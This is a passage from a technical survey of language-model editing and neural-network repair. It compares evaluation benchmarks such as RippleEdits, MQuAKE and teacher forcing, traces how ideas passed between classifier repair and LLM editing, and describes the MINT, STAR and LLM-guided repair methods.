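| GRACE | 0.64–0.69 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.81–0.95 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 0.63–0.68 | 0.26–0.42 | 0.33–0.40 |
| MALMEN | 0.44–0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
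| MEMIT | 0.23–0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.26–0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After successive edits with ROME, MEMIT or MALMEN, the models could no longer solve any of the problems, including those unrelated to the edits. Many outputs were no longer programs. One model edited with PMET, a relative of MEMIT, only repeated "def", the Python keyword that begins a function. Python accepts a long string of these letters as a variable name, so the output counted as valid code but failed every test.

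GRACE, which stores corrections outside the weights, did best by far. But its scores overstate how well the models learned the changes, because a program can pass the tests by avoiding the changed function. Chhetri and colleagues examined this after single edits, on problems where the unedited model had used the function. CodeLlama edited with GRACE solved 41% of these problems but used the changed function correctly in only 13%. On ten other problems that required the changed function, no method solved more than 20% with any model. GRACE also changes a model's behaviour only near its stored keys, so much of its lead may come from the unedited model's ability.

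The edits were also much more demanding for ROME and MEMIT than factual edits are, because each target was a complete program and both methods were designed to insert answers of a few words. This may explain why they performed poorly after a single edit and collapsed completely as edits accumulated, even though MEMIT can insert thousands of short facts into GPT-J.

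## Whether an edited fact is used consistently

Most tests of model editing check whether the model gives the edited fact itself when prompted with the original wording or something similar. But edited models often fail to draw further conclusions from the new fact. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model may still list it among Seattle's landmarks. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies with the editing methods, the tests, or the idea that an edit has one right result.

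### Edits that work in one direction

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. ROME attaches the new value to the key at the last token of "Space Needle". A prompt that begins "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" does not contain that name, so the model may have to answer before the key occurs.

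They also warn that an edited model fills in plausible details that are probably false. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

### Logical consequences in RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, test whether an edited model also makes the further changes that the edit implies. Their test set, RippleEdits, has six criteria. The table illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are the percentages of correct answers from GPT-2 XL.

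| Criterion | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Compositionality I | the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Compositionality II | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Carminowe | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | – | – | – |
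| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | – | – | – |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Cohen and colleagues took 4,000 facts from Wikidata: 2,000 recent ones, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. They kept the recent facts as they were and gave the others false answers. For 54 relation types, they wrote rules by hand to work out what else should change after an edit. The rules produced about 19 to 27 questions per edit. They counted only successful edits and questions for which the model had known the original answer.

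Even so, the editing methods' average scores were only 38% to 66%. Subject aliasing was the exception, at 86.8% or more in every test. The low scores for relation specificity are especially serious because these answers should not have changed. GPT-2 XL answered all of these questions correctly before the edits, but only 37.6% of them after edits with ROME. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts do not detect this damage because they are about other subjects.

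Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. For GPT-J edited with ROME, logical generalization was 53.8% on random facts and 5.5% on popular ones. This may be because more facts depend on a popular subject. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, also calls logical generalization the most challenging criterion.

The edits usually changed the model's answers about related facts, but not to the correct ones. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from a LLaMA model edited with ROME. The model repeated the old answer in 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45% (for example, with "a mystery"), and wrote something false or irrelevant in the rest. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, gave LLaMA an average score 29 points higher than editing it with ROME did.

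### Multi-step questions in MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that require two to four facts in sequence. In one example, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing, because Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

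They used only chains of facts that GPT-J could recall individually. Besides invented edits, they tested real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. Each question had three wordings, and it counted as correct if the model answered at least one of them correctly. The table shows the percentages for GPT-J with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which makes the model write out intermediate steps.

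| Method | Invented edits recalled | Multi-step, invented | With written steps | Multi-step, real | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | – | 40.5 | 39.5 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

The unedited GPT-J could recall every fact but combined them correctly only 40.5% of the time, so even a perfect edit would probably not score much higher. MEMIT inserted almost all the individual facts but scored only 7.0%.

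How ROME and MEMIT store facts probably explains part of this. The question about *WALL-E* never mentions the University of Glasgow, so the key for that edit may not occur while the model processes the question. When the model writes out its steps, the name appears in the text, which is consistent with ROME's improvement from 7.4% to 19.9%. MEND came much closer to the unedited model on real changes, but Zhong and colleagues suspect that it is particularly good at editing a few relations, such as heads of state.

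The paper also proposes MeLLo, which stores edits as text and leaves the model unchanged. The model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each, and checks every answer against the most relevant stored edit. When the memory held only the edits for one question, GPT-J answered 38.9% of questions correctly with invented edits and 85.9% with real ones. When it held the edits for all 1,868 questions about real edits, GPT-J's score on those questions fell to 30.7%, while the stronger GPT-3.5 still reached 85.5%.

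A model can reach the right final answer through wrong steps, so *PokeMQA* (2023) also checks every intermediate answer. In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset of the test set they use for most experiments because some of its edits contradicted one another. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) removes logically invalid cases before using the invented edits.

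### Articles written by edited models

In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Domenic Rosati and colleagues asked edited models to write short articles instead of brief answers. For example, after editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they requested one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where it actually stands. They used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how well the articles reflected the edit, kept other facts correct and avoided contradictions. Most ratings came from a model trained on GPT-4's judgements and a small set of human ones.

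With Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME raised the rating for reflecting the edit from 2.2 to 5.4, but the rating for other facts about the subject fell from 3.5 to 1.9. Putting the new fact in the prompt instead gave ratings of 4.7 and 3.4, respectively. Some articles contained contradictions. One edited model wrote that Nintendo had created the iPod, and in the next sentence that Apple had. Another edit gave the French writer Paul Guimard a Russian birthplace. The model then described a fictitious Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s, but its article about a related person still described the original Guimard.

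Short-answer tests hardly predicted these problems. Their scores correlated at only 0.10 to 0.17 with how well an article reflected the edit, and at −0.08 to 0.05 with whether it kept other facts correct or contradicted itself.

The human ratings are weak evidence, because they cover only 12 edits and the raters agreed poorly (0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was higher, at about 0.65, when annotators only had to decide whether an article supported or contradicted a given statement. This simpler task also showed that ROME's articles kept fewer facts correct than the unedited model's. However, Rosati and colleagues note that some lost facts are legitimate consequences of an edit. For example, an edit that moves a tower to Rome should also change which restaurants are nearby.

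### Supplying part of the answer

Even a test of the edited fact itself can overstate success if the model does not have to write its own answer. Many papers use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator puts the correct answer into the input and checks the model's prediction at each position. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that each prediction then does not depend on the model's earlier predictions.

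Suppose the requested answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edited model would begin with "Marie". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first word wrong but is then given "Wilhelm", and may well continue with "Conrad" and "Röntgen". That would score two out of three, counting each word as one token, although the model might have named Marie Curie if it had generated the whole answer itself.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such choices. They collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering test sets and edited three models to correct the answers each had got wrong, one question at a time. Success averaged 95.6% under the usual evaluation but 38.9% when the models wrote their own answers. It also fell on the older test sets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions were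 not the main cause of the drop.

They then changed parts of the evaluation separately, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. The table shows success rates in percent, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Evaluation | Fine-tuning | r-ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, answer cut to the right length | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
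| Model continues from its own tokens | 100 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| Language model judges the answer, instead of token matching | 100 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Answer no longer cut | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Yang and colleagues blame both teacher forcing and truncating answers, but truncation made by far the larger difference in this sequence. Teacher forcing mattered more when the prompt contained instructions. Removing teacher forcing lowered GRACE's score on such prompts from 41.2% to 3.6%, and fine-tuning's from 93.7% to 80.0%.

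Cutting an answer short hides whatever the model writes next. One edited model repeated Röntgen's name over and over, which shows only that it didn't stop. Another correctly gave April 1st as the day when April Fools' Day ends at noon, but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd", which contradicts the edit. The low scores therefore probably understate how often an edit inserted the fact, but they are a better guide to how often users would get a usable answer. Adding instructions may have helped four of the methods by making the models more likely to stop.

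After 1,000 successive edits, success averaged only 9.3% across all methods and models, though fine-tuning alone still averaged 40.5%.

Models that write out their reasoning can also reject an edit as they reason. In an example from *CRANE* (2026), a model was edited to identify a photograph of the Central Library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit counted as a success under teacher forcing. But when the model wrote freely, it identified the building as UNAM's in its reasoning and rejected the edit. *CRANE* therefore counts an edit as successful only if the answer is right and the reasoning relies on the new fact.

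### The argument from shortcuts

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Wei Liu, Haomei Xu and colleagues argue that such failures may come from the basic aim of editing. Their argument has five steps:

1. Trained networks contain shortcuts, which are ways to change an output without changing the meaning of the input. Adversarial attacks exploit them, for example by adding faint noise that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.
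2. An edit resembles an attack, because both look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. An attack changes the input, and an edit changes the weights.
3. The editing objective rewards the requested word where it is wanted, but includes no examples of similar prompts about the same subject where the word would be wrong.
4. An edit may therefore simply link "Darrieux" to "English", without using the words "mother tongue".
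5. The usual tests of success cannot reveal this, because the requested word is always the right answer.

The argument shows that edits could use shortcuts, but not that they do. The comparison in the second step also ignores that methods such as ROME limit side effects, which an attacker does not need to do. The third step is largely correct, though, because nothing in ROME's objective covers a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not".

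Wei Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on two models, making 2,000 edits in groups of 100. In the first test, they added "not" to the prompt, to the edit, or to both. In the second, they asked the model whether the edited statement was true. The table gives the results for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns of figures show how often the model gave the requested word.

| Test set | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" | Statement judged true |
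|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 70.9% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% | 33.5% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% | 65.8% |

On the first three sets, the edited model usually completed "is not" with the edit's target word. Wei Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four sets. On Wiki-CounterFact, the Llama model completed negated prompts with the target word only 4% to 8% of the time, and AlphaEdit's true-or-false score was no lower than its ordinary score.

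Word order partly explains the failures. GPT and Llama models process text from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edited layer therefore returns the same value there, and only later processing can take account of "not". The same applies to facts learned in training, but the paper does not report how unedited models complete negated prompts. If they often answered "French" after "is not", the test would partly measure how badly these models handle negation in general.

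The tests also don't distinguish failures caused by shortcuts from failures caused by accumulated damage. Suresh and Hariharan had found incoherent text after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, and a model in that state might fail a true-or-false question because of the damage. The scoring may also lower the true-or-false results, because it excludes statements that the model called true both before and after editing but apparently keeps those that changed from true to false.

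There seems to be no published reply to the paper, but the RippleEdits results suggest that edits do more than link a name to a word. A question about the profession of Prince's new sibling can't be answered with "Carminowe", the word the edit was meant to produce. GPT-2 XL edited with ROME still answered 37.9% of such questions correctly, though it may have guessed some.

### Why labels are easier to correct

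A repair to a classifier usually only has to specify the correct label. If it makes SqueezeNet label a photograph as a fox squirrel, no other statement about the squirrel has to change, because the network only outputs labels and can't answer a reversed or negated question or write an article. The label probabilities also add up to one, so a higher probability for "fox squirrel" automatically leaves less for other labels, such as "sea lion". A language model, however, computes its answers to "Where is the Space Needle?" and "What are Seattle's landmarks?" separately, so they can contradict each other.

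Classifier repairs can take shortcuts too, as when Arachne made the answer "cat" more likely. Tests on other photographs revealed this because each photograph already had a correct label. Santurkar and colleagues also used more labelled pictures to test whether an edit carried over to other classes. Before testing whether a model uses an edited fact consistently, someone has to decide what follows from that fact.

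### Edits with no agreed result

Hase and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this decision is often impossible. Researchers want an edited model's statements to remain logically consistent, which makes editing a form of belief revision. Belief revision is the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should respond to new information, and philosophers have worked on it for decades without agreeing on a theory.

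One difficulty is that new information can fit several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the new address would be unknown. Nishi and colleagues ask whether a model edited to name Reggie Miller instead of Michael Jordan as the NBA's most valuable player of 1998 should also place Miller on Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls.

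The right conclusion also depends on what else one believes. Suppose every raven seen so far has been black and only one object in the world remains unseen. If that object turns out to be a green apple, then all ravens are black. But if millions of other objects remain unseen, the apple is hardly any evidence that all ravens are black. Researchers would therefore need to know an edited model's other beliefs to judge whether its conclusion is rational. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked those beliefs.

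Extreme edits are harder still to evaluate. Hase and colleagues want to test whether a model can accept any change, but nobody can list what would follow if the moon were made of cheese. For example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Most edits, such as "The Space Needle is in London", also come without context or any information about who made the claim and on what evidence.

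These objections affect some of the tests more than others. MQuAKE's answer of Beijing assumes that Watt created *WALL-E* while working for the University of Glasgow. One could equally infer that he worked for Pixar, in which case the old answer, Emeryville, would still be correct. But real changes have definite consequences, and a sibling relation always holds in both directions. ROME's score of 0.3% on MQuAKE's real changes is therefore a failure, even if many invented edits have no single right result.

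Hase and colleagues also built a test in which the correct result of an edit is known exactly. They generated sentences from Wikidata facts, with some noise, and trained a language model on them from scratch. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate the correct probability of every related fact after an edit. After edits, the language model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones, so the edits did not carry over properly to related facts.

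## What passed between the two fields and what was found twice

Researchers repairing classifiers and researchers editing language models ended up with similar requirements, formulas and safeguards. These similarities could have arisen independently, so citations, shared baselines and shared authors are better evidence that one group learned from the other. Even so, a citation shows only that researchers knew of a paper, and they may have known of others they didn't cite.

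### Citations, baselines and authors

The best-documented link between the two fields is *Editable Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and colleagues. Sotoudeh and Thakur credit it as the source of their fine-tuning baseline, in which gradient descent changes all the weights until the network classifies every repair image correctly. They point out that Editable Training becomes the same procedure when the original training data are missing. Both papers also use the collection of difficult photographs that contains the fox squirrel. Sotoudeh and Thakur mention this overlap but don't say they took the collection from the earlier paper.

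Six months later, the MEND paper by Mitchell and colleagues cited provable repair, the only work on network repair from software engineering or verification in its reference list. Provable repair minimises either the L1 norm of the update (the sum of the absolute changes) or its L∞ norm (the largest single change), but Mitchell and colleagues describe it as minimising the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes).

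These norms can give quite different repairs. In the small network from the section on provable repair, once Δ₂ is 0.6, the other two changes must satisfy 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ = 1.7.

| Norm | Δ₃ | Δ₄ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.13 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A linear program can minimise the L1 or L∞ norm, but minimising the L2 norm requires a quadratic program. The mistake doesn't affect the MEND paper's objection to weight limits, which applies to any norm.

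Another link is David Bau, who co-wrote the papers on editing image generators and classifiers, as well as the ROME and MEMIT papers. Antonio Torralba co-wrote the first two, and Meng and colleagues thank him in the ROME paper. In the classifier paper, Santurkar and colleagues say they build on the generator method. When they set out the problem, they name collecting more data and training further as the standard way to change a classifier, and don't mention search-based or provable repair. Meng and colleagues' related-work section covers studies of what language models represent, tests of their factual knowledge, and earlier ways of editing transformers, but not repair from software engineering.

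The field of network repair was itself divided. Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper on provable repair cites machine-learning research on editing but not Arachne, the best-known search-based repair method, whose first version had appeared 16 months earlier. Its 61 references include Goldberger and colleagues' work on minimal modifications, *Editable Neural Networks*, and a later paper by Kauschke and Lehmann on patching.

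### Where five shared ideas came from

| Idea | Most likely history | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Success, generality and locality | both fields drew on *Editable Neural Networks* | high for MEND, moderate for provable repair |
| Smallest change | separate versions of an older idea | moderate |
| Localisation | independent | moderate |
| Gated modules | independent | low to moderate |
| Checks against regressions | independent | moderate |

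The requirements have the clearest history, because the MEND paper took its terms from Sinitsin's paper. Sotoudeh and Thakur present their four requirements as conclusions from the squirrel example. They knew Sinitsin's paper, and both lists include locality and efficiency, so it likely influenced them, but they don't acknowledge any influence.

Generality probably entered the two fields separately. The provable-repair paper, which required correct outputs on similar inputs, and the first version of De Cao's paper, which tested edited models on reworded questions, both appeared in April 2021. MEND reused De Cao's reworded questions, so its version of generality more likely came from De Cao than from provable repair.

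The idea of keeping a change small is older than its use in either field. Elastic weight consolidation, one of Sinitsin and colleagues' comparison methods, dates from 2017. Zhu and colleagues proposed their limit on a transformer's weights in December 2020, and the provable-repair paper published four months later doesn't cite them. Mitchell and colleagues discuss Zhu and colleagues' limit and the provable-repair method together. They say such limits may work well in ordinary fine-tuning, where there is plenty of data, but not when a model has to learn from one example. They therefore knew about the repair version and decided against it. ROME's rule came separately, from Bau's work on image generators.

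The localisation methods CARE and causal tracing grew out of different earlier work. Both draw on Pearl's theory of causality, but so does much other research on cause and effect, and the overlap is not evidence of contact between the two fields. Arachne and the knowledge neurons method both use gradients to find important units. This is a standard way of explaining a network's predictions, so either group could have adopted it without knowing about the other.

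The origin of gated modules is harder to trace. Kauschke and Lehmann were diverting inputs to a patch network by 2018, four years before SERAC did something similar with text. But Mitchell and colleagues, who developed SERAC, had already tried an editor that stores corrections in a cache, which they described in an appendix to the MEND paper. It did well on question answering and fact checking but generally failed on Wikipedia passages. SERAC looks like a development of that editor, and MEND's reference list contains none of the work on patching classifiers, so independent discovery is plausible. REASSURE and Transformer-Patcher resemble each other more closely. But Fu and Li based REASSURE on the linear regions of a ReLU network, while Huang and colleagues based Transformer-Patcher on the neurons of an MLP layer, so independent discovery is plausible there too, if less certain.

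Checks against regressions also seem to have two origins. Arachne's control images came from program repair. Sinitsin and colleagues published their control set within months of Arachne's first version, to counter catastrophic forgetting. Mitchell and colleagues likewise relate editing to continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones. The difference still shows in what researchers measure, as NeuRecover's break rate counts individual images, while language-model researchers mostly report averages over a sample of other inputs.

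So editing researchers took their definition of the task largely from machine-learning work on image classifiers, and they took ROME's formula from work on image generators. There is little sign that software engineers' repair methods influenced them.

### MINT: repairing models that write code

Model editing later influenced repair, when software engineers began to repair language models. In *Neuron Patching*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023) introduced MINT, a method for repairing language models that generate code. They cite the repair methods Arachne and CARE as well as the editing methods ROME, MEMIT, MEND and GRACE. They consider classifier repair hard to transfer to models that generate text. They also reject ROME and MEMIT for repairing code models, because both need a named subject and a large sample of text, and a wrong operator in a line of code has no subject.

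MINT treats a failure as a single wrong token. If the model's most probable next token differs from the one in the reference solution, MINT proceeds as follows:

1. It scores the neurons in the MLP layers by multiplying activation by gradient, and keeps the ten that contribute most to the wrong token.
2. It calculates a direction that favours the right token over the wrong one.
3. It tries a change in that direction on each of the ten neurons and keeps the change that best closes the gap between the two tokens' probabilities.
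4. If the right token is still not the most probable, it patches another neuron. After five unsuccessful patches, it restores the original weights.

The direction in step 2 is the normalised difference between two vectors, one for each token. To calculate a token's vector, MINT uses the pseudoinverse of the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores. If the columns of U are the score vectors of all tokens and u is the one for this token, the result is

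s = (UUᵀ)⁻¹u.

This is the same expression that OVE used in 2026 against memorised passages.

MINT then replaces the neuron's output vector r with

r′ = (r + αd) / (1 + α),

where d is the chosen direction and α sets the strength of the patch. Suppose r is (2, 0), d is (0, 1) and α is 1. The new vector is (1, 0.5), so the neuron now promotes the right token but contributes only half as much as before in its original direction. A strong patch can therefore weaken whatever else the neuron did.

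MINT's terms, such as "buggy neuron" and "patch", come from program repair, as does its practice of undoing failed patches. But its choice of MLP neurons rests on language-model research, including the paper on knowledge neurons. Gu and colleagues depart from ordinary debugging by distinguishing the neurons that cause a failure from those that can correct it, and patching the latter. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicts where edits succeed, which supports this distinction.

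### What MINT's results show

Gu and colleagues compared MINT with only one editing method, knowledge neurons, which they adapted to generate text. The table shows the percentage of tokens that matched the reference solution.

| Model | Task | Before repair | Knowledge neurons | MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | Python | 81.0 | 82.8 | 93.5 |
| | Assembly | 92.2 | 92.6 | 98.3 |
| | Bash commands | 61.9 | 65.3 | 86.1 |
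| CodeLlama-7B | Python | 77.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| | Assembly | 82.5 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| | Bash commands | 58.0 | 62.4 | 80.9 |

MINT patched one neuron per corrected failure, compared with about two for the knowledge neurons method, and took between 12 and 32 seconds. But the knowledge neurons method had already done poorly in Meng and colleagues' tests, so beating it is weak evidence of how MINT would compare with MEMIT or MEND.

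The scores also measure success on the same examples that MINT used for the repair. Some of the "failures" were not errors. In one item, the task is to get the first object in a Django database query. The reference solution calls `filter()` without conditions, while StarCoder2 had begun with `all()`, which selects the same records. Classifier repair seldom has this problem, because an image usually has one correct label.

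To measure generality and locality, Gu and colleagues wrote 450 short prompts in 15 groups, such as assignment operators or functions from the same library. If a repair makes the model write `+` instead of `=`, its output should change in the same way on the other prompts in the group, but not on prompts in other groups. Like CounterFact, this benchmark appears to replace tokens that were already correct. A repair therefore scores higher for replacing `=` throughout the group, although `=` may be correct in those prompts.

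On StarCoder2-3B, MINT's repairs changed accuracy by 47.6 percentage points on related prompts and by 5.8 points on unrelated ones. On CodeLlama-7B, the changes were 27.3 and 5.3 points. Repairs made with knowledge neurons did not change accuracy on either kind of prompt.

Two variants of MINT give evidence about localisation. When Gu and colleagues started from randomly chosen neurons, MINT still consistently corrected the failures, but accuracy on related prompts rose by less than one point on every model. So patching almost any neuron could fix the exact prompt, but whether the fix generalised depended on which neuron MINT patched. Trying out patches was a better way to choose neurons than attribution on two of the three models. When Gu and colleagues ranked neurons by their contribution to the failure, without trying the patches first, the gain on related prompts fell from 47.6 to 19.7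 points on StarCoder2-3B and from 27.3 to 4.0 on CodeLlama-7B. It hardly changed on CodeGen-2B, an older model.

Successive repairs could also interfere with one another. In one example, MINT corrected all four wrong tokens in a Bash command, but the repaired model then wrote `path_to`, with an underscore in place of the slash it had previously written correctly.

### STAR and the comparison with gradient descent

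Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, presented a successor, STAR, that changes many neurons together and can correct several failures at once. It starts from the vector v entering an MLP layer's second weight matrix and a direction d that separates the two tokens. It then looks for a change to the matrix that turns v into d. The smallest such change, which a least-squares solver normally returns, is

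Δ = dvᵀ / (vᵀv).

This rank-one update equals ROME's formula with the identity matrix in place of C, so STAR lacks the part of ROME that protects common keys.

In each step, STAR moves a weight against its gradient by the learning rate times the size of the corresponding entry in Δ, rather than applying Δ directly. If the entry is 0.02, the gradient is negative and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.0002. To limit side effects, STAR can restrict the change to certain layers and neurons. It chooses layers by switching off each one in turn and measuring how much the loss changes.

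Gu and colleagues compared STAR with MINT and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the most basic form of fine-tuning. They discuss ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit but tested none of them. On Python code, the share of matching tokens for CodeLlama-7B rose from 76.6% to 82.5% with MINT, 90.9% with SGD and 94.9% with STAR. On StarCoder2-7B, SGD reached 95.1% and STAR 99.3%. On OpenCoder-8B, both reached 99.7%, but SGD took about half as long as STAR.

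They also repeated the side-effect test with new scores for generality and locality. Each score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and is based on how much a repair changes the gap between the two tokens' probabilities.

| Model | Method | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | MINT | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| | SGD | 0.988 | 0.039 |
| | STAR | 0.925 | 0.114 |
| StarCoder2-7B | MINT | 0.000 | 1.000 |
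| | SGD | 0.959 | 0.336 |
| | STAR | 0.929 | 0.683 |
| OpenCoder-8B | MINT | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| | SGD | 0.904 | 0.525 |
| | STAR | 0.378 | 0.891 |

STAR balanced generality and locality better than SGD on StarCoder2-7B. On CodeLlama-7B, its locality was almost as poor as SGD's, and on OpenCoder-8B it preserved unrelated predictions mainly by giving up generality. Fine-tuning showed the same trade-off on CounterFact, with and without a limit on the weights.

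MINT's generality of nearly zero contradicts the earlier paper, which reported substantial effects on related prompts for the same CodeLlama model. The settings probably explain much of the difference. MINT chose the strength of each patch separately in the earlier paper, but in the later one Gu and colleagues fixed it at 0.01 and limited how far any method could move the weights, to make the comparison fair. These restrictions may have left MINT's patches too weak to generalize to other prompts.

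### Choosing the examples for a repair

In MINT and STAR, each failure supplies its own repair example. For broader faults, such as a tendency to produce toxic text, researchers have to decide which of many examples to use. Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, compared five ways of choosing them on four models with 0.8 to 2.8 billion weights:

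- random selection
- K-Center, which spreads the selection over as many kinds of text as possible
- GraNd, which takes the examples with the largest gradients
- CCS, which covers the whole range from easy to difficult examples
- SAPS, their own method, which groups examples by meaning and prefers those far from the centre of their group

Li and Wang judged each selection of data by whether repairing with that fraction worked nearly as well as repairing with all the data. SAPS best balanced reducing toxicity, preserving language ability and limiting computing time. Random selection remained effective for large or robust models, while GraNd and CCS brought little benefit for their extra computation. The best fraction depended on the model and the repair method. Li and Wang devised both SAPS and the three combined scores used to rank the methods, so the result for random selection is more informative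 than SAPS's narrow lead.

NeuRecover had used a related idea for classifiers when it favoured borderline control images. SAPS also looks for unusual examples, but it uses them to compute the repair, and an example far from the centre of its group isn't necessarily close to a wrong answer.

The study also shows that "repair" is now used for methods most machine-learning researchers would call fine-tuning. Li and Wang apply the word to training on non-toxic text and to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Of the methods they tested, IRepair is the most closely linked to software engineering. It updates only the parts of a model most responsible for the unwanted behaviour. Li and Wang trace this approach to fault localisation and to program slicing, which isolates the lines of a program that affect a given result.

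### Provable repair at the scale of transformers

Provable repair has been extended to language much more slowly. The three networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired have 13,350, 88,010 and 727,626 weights, while the code models that MINT repaired have two to seven billion weights. WARP, the 2026 method for transformers, still covers only text classifiers.

The size of the vocabulary is as much of an obstacle as the number of weights. The 752 difficult photographs required 6,016 inequalities in total. For StarCoder2, which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a ten-token answer to one exact prompt would need nearly half a million inequalities.

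### Language models that choose the repair

In two papers from November 2026, a language model chooses the repair. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) damaged a network in a known way and let another model try to repair it. They could then check the repair against the damage, as Sohn and colleagues had done for Arachne by adding noise. Bolla and colleagues used five small transformers with 70 million to 500 million weights. Their related-work section discusses MEND, ROME and MEMIT but not classifier repair.

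The main experiment changed 64 columns of the MLP output matrix in each of two layers, so that the network favoured words of hesitation over the right answers. The task was to complete sentences with adjectives such as "hot" or "cold". Each sentence began with a distracting clause, and a network that used only this clause could get at most half the answers right.

The repairing model saw some of the damaged network's outputs and statistics about its weights and activations. It could not see the original weights or the test questions. It chose layers, columns, a direction and a strength, and the software then carried out the edit

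W′ = W − αUUᵀWM,

where the columns of U are the chosen directions, M selects the columns of W to change, and α is the strength. With α = 1, the edit removes everything that the selected columns contribute in those directions. The model could test up to five candidates on 32 development questions, and each test started again from the damaged weights.

When researchers know exactly how a network was damaged, they can tell whether a repair restored its weights or only its behaviour. Suppose a column of weights was originally (1, 2) and the fault added (3, 0), so the damaged column is (4, 2). Removing the first component gives (0, 2), which eliminates the fault but also part of the original column. The network may answer correctly again even though its weights are still wrong.

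Bolla and colleagues compared the language model's choices with a fixed rule for the same edit and with a black-box search that had the same number of attempts. On SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5, the language model did as well as the search. On Pythia, the repaired network answered 65.62% of the test questions correctly when the language model chose the edit, 66.15% with the fixed rule and 0% with the search. Over three runs of 64 questions each, the language model and the fixed rule differed by one correct answer.

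A second fault affected both attention and MLP weights. A scripted procedure and the language model chose from the same set of edits, and both raised the average over the five networks from 24.89% to 71.25%. The recovery therefore came more from the available edits than from how the model chose among them. On undamaged networks, the scripted edits made little difference and sometimes lowered the scores. The experiment was not completely blind, because the setup returned the name of the fault type, which could reveal how many columns or directions the fault involved.

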